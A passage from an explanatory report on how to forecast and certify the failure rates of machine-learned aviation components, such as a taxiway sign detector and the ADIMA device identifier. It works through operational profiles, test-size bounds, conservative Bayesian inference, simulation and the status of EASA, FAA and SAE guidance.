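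The outages also provide little information about trained models. In the last three years, investigators assigned a cause from Yim's list to only about 43% of them, and machine learning accounted for 2.9% of all outages. Experiments on the live service accounted for 18.6% and data problems for 11.3%. A forecast of total outages could be accurate and still miss a large change in the rate of mispredictions.

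Disengagement counts have a different weakness, since they depend on the test driver as well as the car. A cautious driver takes over more often, and a dangerous manoeuvre is not counted if nobody intervenes. The equivalent for the braking system would be to count how often pilots report a missing alert, but pilots who saw the sign themselves and turned in time might not notice that the alert was missing.

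## How can failures be forecast without counting faults?

Growth curves and learning curves extrapolate a trend. Developers can also estimate directly how often a finished model will fail in service. Grouped by condition, Pai's sum over single inputs is the misprediction rate weighted by the operational profile:

*p* = Σₖ *w*ₖ *m*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the share of inputs that occur under condition *k*, and *m*ₖ is the model's misprediction rate under that condition. Pai proves that, if all wrong answers count equally, this sum equals what is called the generalisation error in machine learning. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) equates it with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. The formula does not include a count of faults, so the result is the same whether the sign detector's misses at dusk are treated as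 one fault or ten.

### From a safety objective to a permitted miss rate

Pai uses this measure to work out how good the sign detector has to be. He starts from the objective for a minor failure condition, at most 10⁻³ per flight hour. In their safety assessment, Dmitriev and colleagues gave missed signs a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. They expected two No Entry signs on an average four-hour flight, so they halved this to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai gives this limit per flight or taxi operation, but the halving makes most sense if the limit applies to each approach to a sign.

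The component has twelve images to find the sign. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers 15.4 metres per second, so it travels 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The network has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. Twelve images in that time is about ten per second.

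Because the post-processing needs six detections to confirm a sign, the component fails if the network misses it in seven or more of the twelve images. If each image has the same miss probability *q* and the images are independent, the probability of this is

Pr(no confirmation) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, *i*) *q*ⁱ (1 − *q*)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images the network misses. Setting the sum equal to 2 × 10⁻⁴ gives *q* ≈ 0.124. A network that misses one sign in eight could thus be good enough. Pai rounds the limit down to 0.1, at which the component would fail on about 5 in 100,000 approaches, a quarter of what the objective allows.

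The permitted miss rate depends heavily on the confirmation threshold. It would be about 17% if the rule required five detections and about 8% if it required seven. But a low threshold makes false alerts more likely, and Pai acknowledges that his requirements are too optimistic because they do not yet include false alerts.

### When images fail together

Now suppose the twelve images are wholly dependent, so the network detects the sign in either all of them or none. The confirmation rule then has no effect, so the component fails as often as the network does. The permitted miss rate drops from 12.4% to 0.02%, a factor of about 600.

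Real images lie somewhere in between. In the earlier example of the two airports, the network's average miss rate of 6.1% at the first airport is well within Pai's limit. But if 2% of approaches take place at dusk, and images are independent apart from the light, the result is very different:

| Condition | Share of approaches | Miss rate per image | Chance of no confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusk | 2% | 60% | 67% |
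| Other | 98% | 5% | 0.00005% |
| All approaches | 100% | 6.1% | 1.3% |

The component misses the sign on 1.3% of approaches, 66 times the limit, and nearly all of the misses happen at dusk. To meet the objective, the developers would have to reduce the miss rate at dusk to about 23%. Improving the network's performance in daylight would make almost no difference.

Pai recognises that images from one video are not independent. He argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements, though not for verifying them, and that a component verified against his requirements will meet the safety objective. The example shows that the average miss rate per image is not enough to ensure this. However, Pai also requires the whole component to meet the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and he insists that developers verify the component with dependent data. They should therefore test complete approaches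 and count missing confirmations.

### How many tests a target requires

If a component fails with probability *p* on each approach, the probability that it completes *n* independent approaches without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*np*). As in the audit of labels, claiming with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most *p* therefore requires about 3/*p* approaches without a failure.

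For a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, this means 15,000 approaches, or 7,500 flights with two signs each. If the component fails once during the test, the number of approaches rises to about 23,700. An airline could collect this much video, but wrong labels in 0.02% of the approaches could hide as many failures as the limit allows.

For a catastrophic failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same rule requires three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000. It is three times Butler and Finelli's figure for hand-written software because the rule requires 95% confidence. The calculation doesn't depend on how developers produced the component, so the problem is the same for machine-learned and hand-written components.

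Littlewood and Strigini described the limit in another way in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone with no prior opinion might consider every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. After *n* demands without a failure, they should put the chance that the next *n* will also be failure-free at (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), or about one half. A failure-free record thus supports a forecast for a period of about the same length, but not for a period thousands of times longer.

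The approaches also have to be independent. Suppose a component has a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per approach but tends to fail several times in a row, for example because all of an evening's approaches share the same light. If each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another on the next approach, failures come in groups of ten on average, with long gaps between the groups. The component then has a 74% chance of passing 15,000 consecutive approaches, compared with 5% if its failures were independent. The developers would need about 150,000 approaches for the same confidence that 15,000 independent ones give.

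Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that departures from independence were believed to have a negligible effect when failures are absent or rare, but they asked for further study. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite later work in which small departures had a significant impact. Developers would be wise to spread their tests over many airports, days and seasons.

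### Bounds from learning theory

Learning theory offers formulas for the number of examples that developers need. Pai uses one called Hoeffding's inequality for a model that is already fixed. If *n* independent test images give a certain miss rate, the true rate differs from it by more than ε with a probability of at most δ, provided that

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, half the distance between his requirement of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124. The formula then requires 26,393 images. It is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of inputs. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would require about 6,800 images.

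If the developers take only one image from each approach to keep the images independent, they need 26,393 approaches. Testing the whole component at the same 99.9% confidence would take about 34,500 approaches without a failure. That is not many more, and the test would also account for the dependence between images, which the miss rate per image leaves out.

Hoeffding's inequality is also poorly suited to rare failures, because the required number of approaches grows with 1/ε². For a component with a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴, ε might be 10⁻⁴, which would require 380 million approaches.

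Other bounds use the training set, so developers need no separate test data. This is harder because the algorithm has chosen the weights to fit those same images. The bound must hold for every function the network could have learned, so it depends on how flexible the network is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the model can label in every possible yes-or-no pattern, using different weights for each pattern if necessary. A straight line in a plane can separate three suitably placed points in every possible way, but no set of four, so its VC dimension is 3.

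*Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, gives a common form of the bound. For a VC dimension *d*, the number of examples *n* has to satisfy

*n*ε²/8 = *d* ln(2e*n*/*d*) + ln(4/δ)

where ε is now the largest acceptable difference between the misprediction rate in training and the true one. With *d* = 10,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the solution is about 390 million examples. The survey's table has 12.6 billion, which does not match its formula. For some favourable problems, 12,500 examples can be enough, so the formula says little about how many a particular network needs.

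In an example from Delseny and colleagues, with a VC dimension of 100,000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound requires about 10¹⁵ examples, which a camera recording ten images per second would need about three million years to collect. By the survey's formula, that many examples would limit the difference to about 0.00014, a little less than the braking component's whole failure limit. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls such theory overly pessimistic for complex models, which typically reach the desired accuracy with far fewer examples. The bounds are correct but too loose to be useful forecasts for a large network, so developers do better to hold back a test set.

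### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculations so far use only the component's test results. Bayesian inference can also include the developers' other knowledge of the component. The assessor first assigns a probability to each possible value of the failure probability, which gives the prior distribution, and then updates it with the test results to get the posterior distribution.

Nobody can justify a complete prior for a neural network. Zhao and colleagues warn that convenient choices, such as treating all values as equally likely, add assumptions and can make the result dangerously optimistic. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, then uses the prior that gives the worst forecast among all those consistent with that statement.

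For example, the developers might be 90% sure that the braking component fails on at most 1 in 10,000 approaches, and have no opinion about the remaining 10%. They then test it on 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. How sure can they be that it meets the limit of 2 in 10,000?

The worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest value allowed. It puts the other 10% just above 2 in 10,000, where the component breaks the limit by so little that tests are least likely to reveal it. A component of the first kind passes the tests with a probability of e^(−1.5), or 0.223, and one of the second kind with a probability of e^(−3), or 0.050. By Bayes' rule, the posterior confidence is

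0.9 × 0.223 / (0.9 × 0.223 + 0.1 × 0.050) ≈ 0.976

The developers' confidence has risen from 90% to at least 97.6%, whatever their full opinion is. If they had been only 50% sure at the start, they would be 82% sure after the tests and would need about 29,400 approaches to reach 95%. The method can therefore be stricter than the 3/*p* rule.

Salako and Muhammad solve a related problem, the chance that the component will also complete the next *m* demands after *k* demands without a failure. With the same prior belief, the developers have to find the value *y* for the doubtful 10% that makes this chance φ as small as possible:

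φ = [0.9(1 − 0.0001)^(*k*+*m*) + 0.1(1 − *y*)^(*k*+*m*)] / [0.9(1 − 0.0001)^*k* + 0.1(1 − *y*)^*k*]

Salako and Muhammad prove that there is only one worst value, *y*, which satisfies φ = (1 − *y*)^*m* × (*m* + *k*)/*k*. For *k* = 15,000 and *m* = 1,000, *y* is about 0.000167 and φ about 0.903. The worst case lies between the extremes, as in Bishop and Bloomfield's bound.

Before the tests, the developers could claim only an 81% chance of completing 1,000 approaches. No amount of testing would raise this above 90.5%, because their prior statement allows the failure probability to be exactly 1 in 10,000. To claim more, they would also have to state a belief about lower values.

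The worst value is 0.000167 in this second calculation, compared with just above 0.0002 in the first. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and a particular set of observations. Developers who reuse it for another claim may get an optimistic answer without noticing.

The method can also handle dependent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) adds the correlation between tests as a second unknown. The assessor states how confident they are that the tests are independent, or that failures tend to follow each other, and the method finds the worst combination. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) derives similar worst-case results for a limit on the failure probability per execution.

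The 90% figure is the weak point. Zhao and colleagues want to derive such figures from development work, such as formal verification of the network's robustness and studies of generalisation error. They compare this with Littlewood and Rushby's "possible perfection". Good data, a suitable structure and careful training can give some confidence that approximation error and estimation error are both zero, leaving only the unavoidable Bayes error. This seems optimistic for a network with millions of weights, which engineers can't check line by line as they can the code of a simple program.

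### Dividing the inputs into cells

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) calculate the failure probability by dividing the input space into small cells. For each cell, they estimate how often its inputs occur and how often the model gets them wrong, multiply the two, and add the results across all cells. The formula is again *p* = Σ *w* × *m*, but with cells instead of broad conditions such as dusk.

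Their first example is a set of points in a square, each with one of two labels, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. They work in four steps:

1. They measure the smallest distance between two points with different labels, 0.004013, and choose cells with a side of 0.004. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. They assume that cells this small contain only one correct label.
2. They estimate the operational profile from the data. The method places a small smooth hill over each recorded point and adds the hills together, so that cells near many points receive a high probability.
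3. They draw random inputs from each cell, run the model on them and record the share of wrong answers. The correct label comes from the data points in the cell. If the cell is empty, they let the model label random inputs and take the majority answer as correct. A cell with conflicting labels counts as wrong throughout.
4. They multiply the two estimates for each cell, add up the results, and calculate an upper limit from the uncertainty of the estimates.

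They applied the method to this example and two similar datasets:

| Dataset | Cells | Misprediction rate in ordinary test | Average over cells, unweighted | Estimated failure probability | Upper limit (97.5% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

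In the first example, weighting raises the estimate from 0.298% to 0.489% because the model is weakest near the boundary between the labels, where many of the data points lie. The method is meant to capture this effect.

The comparison with the ordinary test is more worrying. Dong and colleagues assume that their data represent the operational profile. If the test points do too, the ordinary misprediction rate estimates the same failure probability as their method. Yet that rate is above the method's upper limit in all three cases, and almost ten times as high for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' robustness, but empty cells could also explain it. If the model is wrong throughout an empty cell, the majority answer is wrong too, and the method records the cell as nearly perfect. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which would fit the larger difference,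 although small test sets could have contributed too.

The upper limits also look too low. For the first example, the table lists a variance of 0.000004, which would put the limit at about 0.88%. The published limit of 0.490% follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

The space of possible images has too many cells to examine them all. Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image into a few numbers, 8 for handwritten digits and 16 for small colour photographs. They estimate the operational profile from these numbers, then test the model on slightly altered images around a random sample of points. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, including a pipe and a gas tank, and on a real ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs.

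Dong and colleagues also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the model is trained on images altered to cause errors. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability for the digits, the photographs and the underwater vehicle. On the ground vehicle, it reduced the average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, which a test of robustness alone would have missed. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the model less reliable overall.

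Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions, including that the inputs within a cell are equally likely, that the estimates for different cells are independent, and that the model does better than random guessing in every cell. They admit that the last assumption is strong if the model has failure regions, and suggest labelling more of the empty cells. For the sign detector, the first step is doubtful. At dusk, a No Entry sign and another sign can produce the same grey patch, so the smallest distance between images with different labels may be zero, in which case no cell would be small enough.

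### Simulated runway approaches

Developers can describe each input image by a few physical quantities instead of by its pixels. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) propose this in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* for a network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Under their safety assessment, the network may miss the runway on at most 1 in 10,000 approaches.

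The demonstration describes a landing approach by two quantities, the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. Each has an assumed probability distribution. The angle is usually close to 3 degrees, and the distance ranges from 0 to 4 nautical miles, with short distances more likely. A simulator produces the runway image for any combination of the two.

An algorithm called Bayesian safety validation selects each combination to simulate using a simple statistical model that predicts where the network fails. It updates the model after each run. It needs far fewer runs than random sampling because it can concentrate on the edge of the failure region. It then weights the predicted failures by the assumed distributions to estimate the failure probability.

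Durand and colleagues deliberately stopped after 33 runs, when the estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, to show what developers can do if a network fails its requirement. One option is to use the network only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, which they say could bring the probability below 10⁻⁴. About 18% of their assumed distribution lies beyond 2 miles, so for the drop to be that large, the network must fail there about 3% of the time. The restriction would require no retraining, but another source of guidance would have to cover the earlier part of the approach.

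The estimate treats distance as something that varies from one approach to another, but an aircraft passes through every distance on each approach. The result is therefore closer to a failure rate per image than per approach, and converting between them requires a rule like Pai's and an assumption about dependence. The estimate also uses only two quantities, which cannot describe fog, a low sun or a wet runway. Durand and colleagues chose two for illustration and name others, such as time of day, but each added quantity needs its own distribution and more simulator runs.

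The simulator also has to resemble reality. The test set of real images contains 3,488 pictures from only nine flights, while directly demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. Simulation must supply the rest of the evidence, but comparison with nine flights can reveal only the simulator's larger errors. Durand and colleagues suggest flying some of the combinations that the algorithm selected and comparing the results.

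### If the operational profile is wrong

Every forecast here depends on the operational profile. Developers can write the profile down, as Durand and colleagues do, or rely on test approaches that resemble those in service. Delseny and colleagues point out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. For images, they consider it possible to detect some unrepresentative datasets but not to guarantee that a dataset is representative.

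The sum of *w*ₖ*m*ₖ shows how much a wrong profile can distort the estimate. If no condition is more than *c* times as frequent in service as in the tests, the failure probability in service is at most *c* times that in the tests. Suppose 2% of the 15,000 test approaches took place at dusk, but 10% of approaches to a northern airport in winter do. Then *c* is 5, and the developers can claim a limit of only 1 in 1,000 there instead of 2 in 10,000. If the airport has flickering LED signs and the tests included none, *c* is infinite and the tests give no limit.

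Moderate errors in the profile therefore weaken a forecast in proportion to their size, while a missing condition can invalidate it. Neither problem is solved by more tests of the same kind or by basic conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the worst-case prior but not the worst-case profile. Zhao and colleagues call changes to the profile a major challenge and cite research on treating them conservatively. The learning-theory bounds hold for any distribution, but only if the inputs in service come from the same distribution as the examples.

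Developers can at least measure the profile, since that requires no labels. Aircraft could record light, weather and camera images on ordinary flights long before the braking system goes into service. Dong and colleagues suggest continuing to estimate the profile during operation and using a statistical test to detect sudden changes. Developers could then recalculate the failure probability for each airport from the same misprediction rates.

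### After retraining

All these forecasts apply to one fixed model. If the developers retrain the sign detector after a failure, the 15,000 approaches are evidence about the old version, and only a conservative share of them can count as evidence about the new one.

The developers lose less if they have kept the video. An alert during the tests does not change what the camera recorded, so they can run the new version on the same approaches within hours. However, they can't use approaches that influenced the retraining as independent evidence. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate team keep the test data and tell the developers only in general terms where the model failed. Each report still reveals something about the test set, so the team will eventually need video of new approaches.

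Collecting new approaches is practical for the braking system. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making four flights a day and meeting two signs per flight, would record 15,000 approaches in 19 days. But for a function with a failure limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the developers could not complete the test for even one version.

The calculated forecasts are easier to renew after retraining. The operational profile depends on the airports, not the model, so it stays the same. Dong and colleagues would only have to repeat the tests within the cells, which took 0.04 seconds per cell in their first example, or about 42 minutes in total. Durand and colleagues would rerun the simulator. Both teams would also have to recheck their assumptions, because a retrained model may do worse than random guessing in a cell where the old one did well, or react differently to the simulator's artificial images.

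Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A version that just misses the target has a 5% chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If the developers test 20 such versions, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. So they need to record failed attempts as well as the successful one, and to set a stricter confidence level if they expect to make many.

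## What evidence do aviation authorities accept?

Developers who have corrected the sign detector's data and forecast its failures must still convince an aviation authority that their evidence is sufficient. As of late 2026, neither the European agency EASA nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has finished rules for learned components. Applicants must agree with the authority on what evidence each project needs, using documents that are mostly proposals or drafts.

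### Which documents are in force

EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper on machine learning and published Issue 02 in March 2024. Issue 02 covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with them as a team. The levels describe how people and the system share the work, not how much harm a failure could do. The braking system would be Level 1 if it only alerted the pilots, but probably Level 2 if it also braked by itself. EASA states that the paper is not "definitive or detailed guidance", but EASA may refer to it in a certification project, so an applicant may have to meet objectives that are not in any regulation.

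In November 2025, EASA took a first step towards binding rules by proposing detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to the comments as of 10 September. EASA plans a second proposal to apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation.

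EASA (2026) also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. These additions have little relevance to a sign detector whose supervised training ends before it enters service.

SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint industry standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the seventh draft. The draft covers only supervised learning completed before service, and developers can't use it above assurance level C. An SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE asked for more by mid-September in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), a notice of 1 August. At that time, the committee hoped to publish in June 2026.

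The FAA's Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance, published in 2024, is a plan for developing methods, not a set of requirements. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and intends to start with low-risk uses. Luettig and colleagues describe the FAA's approach as bottom-up because it works with applicants to gain experience before writing guidelines. EASA instead started with high-level objectives and is refining them as applicants try them out.

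| Document | Latest known status | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024, not binding | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA proposal on AI trustworthiness | Comments closed, responses awaited in September 2026 | Systems that assist or cooperate with people |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds Level 3 and further AI techniques |
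| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft in August 2025, publication then planned for June 2026 | Supervised learning before service, up to assurance level C |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024, not binding | Learned AI first, learning AI later |

In its concept paper, EASA also anticipates limits on learned components at assurance levels A and B until it has more experience with them. The paper and the draft standard therefore focus on functions whose failure would have at most major effects.

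An authority can approve a new kind of design by issuing a special condition, which adds requirements to the existing rules. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* uses a special condition because the certification specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover learned systems. EASA has also worked on several such projects. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager expected that one of them, a traffic detection system, might be certified early in 2026. Its safety assessment would continue after it entered service.

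### Learning assurance step by step

EASA calls its process for machine-learned components "learning assurance". The usual diagram of ordinary development is a V, with engineers working down from system requirements to code and back up through testing. EASA extends this V into a W, as Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues show in the executive summary of *MLEAP*. The first V ends with a verified trained model. In the second, engineers turn that model into software for the aircraft and verify it again.

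1. **Requirements.** Engineers allocate system requirements to the learned component and define its operational design domain. For the sign detector, the requirements would include the permitted miss rate.
2. **Data management.** They collect, label and prepare the data, then check that the data are correct, complete and representative.
3. **Learning process management.** Before training, they choose the model structure, the algorithm and the measures by which they will judge the result. If they chose the measure afterwards, they could pick one on which the model happened to do well.
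4. **Training.** They train candidate models and balance bias against variance. Suppose they train the detector on several different samples of images. If it misses the same dusk signs every time, the model may be too simple, which is bias. If the misses change with each sample, it depends too much on the particular training images, which is variance.
5. **Learning process verification.** They measure the trained model's performance on data held back from training. They also check its robustness to disturbed inputs and the stability of its results.
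6. **Implementation.** They convert the trained model into the version that will run on the aircraft, which EASA calls the inference model. They then verify this version and integrate it with the rest of the system.
7. **Independent data and learning verification.** People other than the developers review the data and the learning process again. They might notice, for instance, that a quality filter removed most dusk images before anyone counted them.

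Conventional system verification follows. The order is less strict in practice, because engineers may have to return to the data after a poor result at step 5.

### Which steps remove faults and which forecast failures

Most of these steps support fault removal because they reveal faults that developers can correct. Only a few help estimate how often the component will fail in service.

| Activity | What developers learn | Purpose |
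|---|---|---|
| Data verification | Where labels are wrong or conditions missing | Fault removal |
| Checks of the training process | Whether the model is too simple or too dependent on its sample | Fault removal |
| Robustness and stability checks | Where small changes alter the answer | Mainly fault removal |
| Inference model verification | Whether conversion changed the behaviour | Fault removal |
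| Performance on the test set | How often the model is wrong, and on which images | Both |
| Generalisation guarantees | How much worse it may do on new inputs | Fault forecasting |
| Monitoring in service | Whether inputs or performance have changed | Mainly fault forecasting |

The test set serves both purposes, although images that developers have used to correct the model can no longer support a forecast.

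Generalisation guarantees are the closest thing to a formal forecast in learning assurance. The learning-theory bounds discussed earlier are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Belkacem and colleagues found that some measures calculated from the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so developers who selected a model by such a measure would tend to choose one that does worse on new images.

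In-service monitoring checks whether the forecast's assumptions still hold. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour. The developers of the sign detector could record how dark each image is and compare these levels with those in the test data. This would reveal a new operating condition before anyone knew whether the detector was failing in it.

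None of these steps calls for an estimate of how many faults remain, and none gives credit for reliability growth. EASA's September 2026 paper includes neither in its list of evidence. This continues the position in DO-178C, which gives no credit for reliability models. An audit that puts an upper limit on the share of wrong labels would still be useful as evidence of data quality. But a fall in the detector's miss rate over ten rounds of retraining would not replace evidence that the final version meets its requirements.

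The draft standard gives even less scope for a fault count. SAE and EUROCAE's presentation treats a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". A qualified model may have open problem reports, which are records of known, unresolved problems. An authority can count these reports, but they don't include an estimate of undiscovered problems.

The same presentation equates safety in machine learning with reaching performance thresholds and accepting some errors, so "correct" can't mean here that every answer is right, as it does in Pai's definition. A sign detector that misses 8% of signs in single images could be correct if its requirement allows 10%. Its developers wouldn't have to remove the cause of each miss, but they would need to show that allowing 10% is safe. This can be hard when the misses all happen at dusk, as the example of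 the two airports shows.

EASA also considers the tools that developers use. If people fully and independently verify a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, which is a separate demonstration that it works reliably. For example, a program that proposes labels for the airport images might not need qualification if people check every label. If they check only the labels it marks as uncertain, they are relying on it for the rest, and it would need qualification to a level that matches the risk.

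### The ADIMA case

Luettig and colleagues applied EASA's objectives to ADIMA, a system that identifies devices connected to a shared aircraft computer. Their demonstration uses LEDs, which can be told apart because the voltage at a given current depends on the colour. At start-up, ADIMA measures the voltage at several currents and passes the resulting curve to an autoencoder. This is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on LED curves should reconstruct other LED curves well and the curve of a motor badly. ADIMA measures the difference as

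MSE = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*v*ᵢ − *v̂*ᵢ)²

where *n* is the number of measured points, *v*ᵢ is a measured value and *v̂*ᵢ its reconstruction. If the difference is small enough, a second network identifies the type of LED, and ADIMA assigns it a task such as cabin lighting.

The safety assessment gives very different ratings to different wrong answers:

| Wrong answer | Possible effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|
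| Wrong LED colour | Minor inconvenience | No safety effect |
| Healthy LED identified as broken | Early maintenance | Minor |
| Broken LED identified as healthy | Light missing although the system believes it is on | Major |
| Another device accepted as an LED | Possible fire | Catastrophic |

A single accuracy figure would be nearly useless as evidence here. A version that confuses colours 50 times in 10,000 tests could be safe, while one whose only mistake is accepting a motor could start a fire. The developers need a separate requirement and separate test data for each row.

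The required assurance level also depends on the use. Luettig and colleagues assign level D to cabin lighting and level A to emergency lighting, where a complete failure to detect the lights would be hazardous. Emergency lighting would therefore fall outside the draft standard, even though it uses the same technology.

ADIMA reportedly complied with EASA's development process and met key objectives. Many other objectives did not apply because EASA's framework centres on the people who use a system. ADIMA makes its decision automatically at start-up, so the objectives for explaining outputs to users or sharing tasks with them were presumably among these. ADIMA did not fail the inapplicable objectives, but they provide no assurance, so its case relies mainly on the objectives for data, training and verification.

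Luettig and colleagues also assessed ADIMA with the Overarching Properties, a framework that a working group developed with NASA and the FAA. An applicant may propose any method of compliance but has to argue for three properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete compared with what people want.
- **Correctness:** the implementation does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
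- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant breaks each argument into smaller claims until an item of evidence, such as a test report, supports each one. Doing this in ADIMA revealed several "defeaters", or reasons to doubt an argument. More generally, Luettig and colleagues found no settled way to validate requirements expressed through data, judge how much verification is enough, quantify uncertainty, or rule out unintended behaviour. These questions remain open even if a project meets every applicable objective.

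Innocuity seems particularly hard to show for ADIMA. Its developers can measure many LEDs in a laboratory, but not every other device that someone might connect by mistake. An unmeasured device could have a curve close enough to an LED's for the autoencoder to accept it.

Luettig and colleagues therefore don't rely on the networks alone. Their safety assessment calls for redundant parts of different designs in the emergency lighting, so that one common cause cannot disable it. The system also has to ignore LEDs in poor condition and report them for maintenance. These measures limit the effects of a wrong output even if the developers don't know why it occurred.

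### NASA's list of evidence

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report intended to help the FAA and industry, covers fixed neural networks trained by supervised learning, as the draft standard does. It defines evidence as a product of the work, such as a dataset or test log, together with a factual statement about it that others can verify. A folder of 10,000 test images becomes evidence only when the developers add such a statement, for example that 200 of the images show dusk and the detector missed 30 of the signs in them.

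The report separates assurance of the component from assurance of the model inside it. Developers have to show that the component contributes correctly to the system's function and doesn't contribute to failure conditions of the aircraft. They also have to show that the model generalises to new inputs and withstands disturbed or unexpected ones. At a minimum, the data must be representative, relevant, complete and accurate.

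Showing that a component doesn't contribute to a failure condition is different from showing that it usually works. The braking system's detector could find nearly every No Entry sign and still give so many false alerts that the crew begin to ignore it, which would weaken the protection it was meant to add.

Agogino and colleagues want performance evidence at three points: during model development, after development is complete, and after the model is converted into an executable version. Comparing these measurements can help with fault removal. If the detector's miss rate rises from 6% to 9% after conversion, the likely cause is the implementation, perhaps a loss of numerical precision, and new training images would not help. Other evidence concerns the requirements, the choice of algorithm, the integration of the model, and how well the data cover the requirements.

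This list largely agrees with learning assurance, which is somewhat reassuring for an applicant who has to satisfy both authorities. However, Agogino and colleagues don't consider how much evidence is enough for a given criticality, and leave that to a later revision. EASA says that the effort should match the safety risk and the reliance on the system, which is sensible but doesn't tell the developers of the sign detector whether they need 5,000 test approaches or 50,000.

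### Do engineers have to understand the component?

Some researchers doubt that any amount of this evidence could be enough for a critical function. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that assuring a critical system requires thoroughly understanding how its critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for learned components. They would minimise the trust placed in the network and surround it with simpler systems that guard against its mistakes, rather than try to make the network itself trustworthy.

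Testing alone can't show that a component meets the strictest targets, so engineers need some other reason to believe that it will almost never fail. A short program may be "possibly perfect" in Littlewood and Rushby's sense, but a network that misses a known share of signs at dusk is not. Its developers may know the miss rate precisely but be unable to predict which sign it will miss next.

In the taxiing example, a guard could compare the aircraft's position with an airport map and warn the crew whenever they approach a prohibited area. It could be simple enough for engineers to understand completely, and it would work equally well at dusk. It would still fail if the airport had closed a taxiway that morning and nobody had updated the map. Using the camera to detect the new sign would make the alert depend on the network again.

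*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aviation companies, explains why this problem is common. Aviation is adopting machine learning for tasks that conventional engineering can't readily solve, such as perception in poor visibility. If conventional engineering could supply an independent guard with the same abilities as the network, the network would often be of little use.

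Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many guards also need machine learning to perceive their surroundings, so they see a range of possible designs between trusting the network and trusting only conventional parts. When a guard has to use machine learning, they suggest combining different kinds of system and restricting each to a small set of conditions. These measures can reduce the reliance on any one model, but two networks trained on the same daylight images may still miss the same sign.

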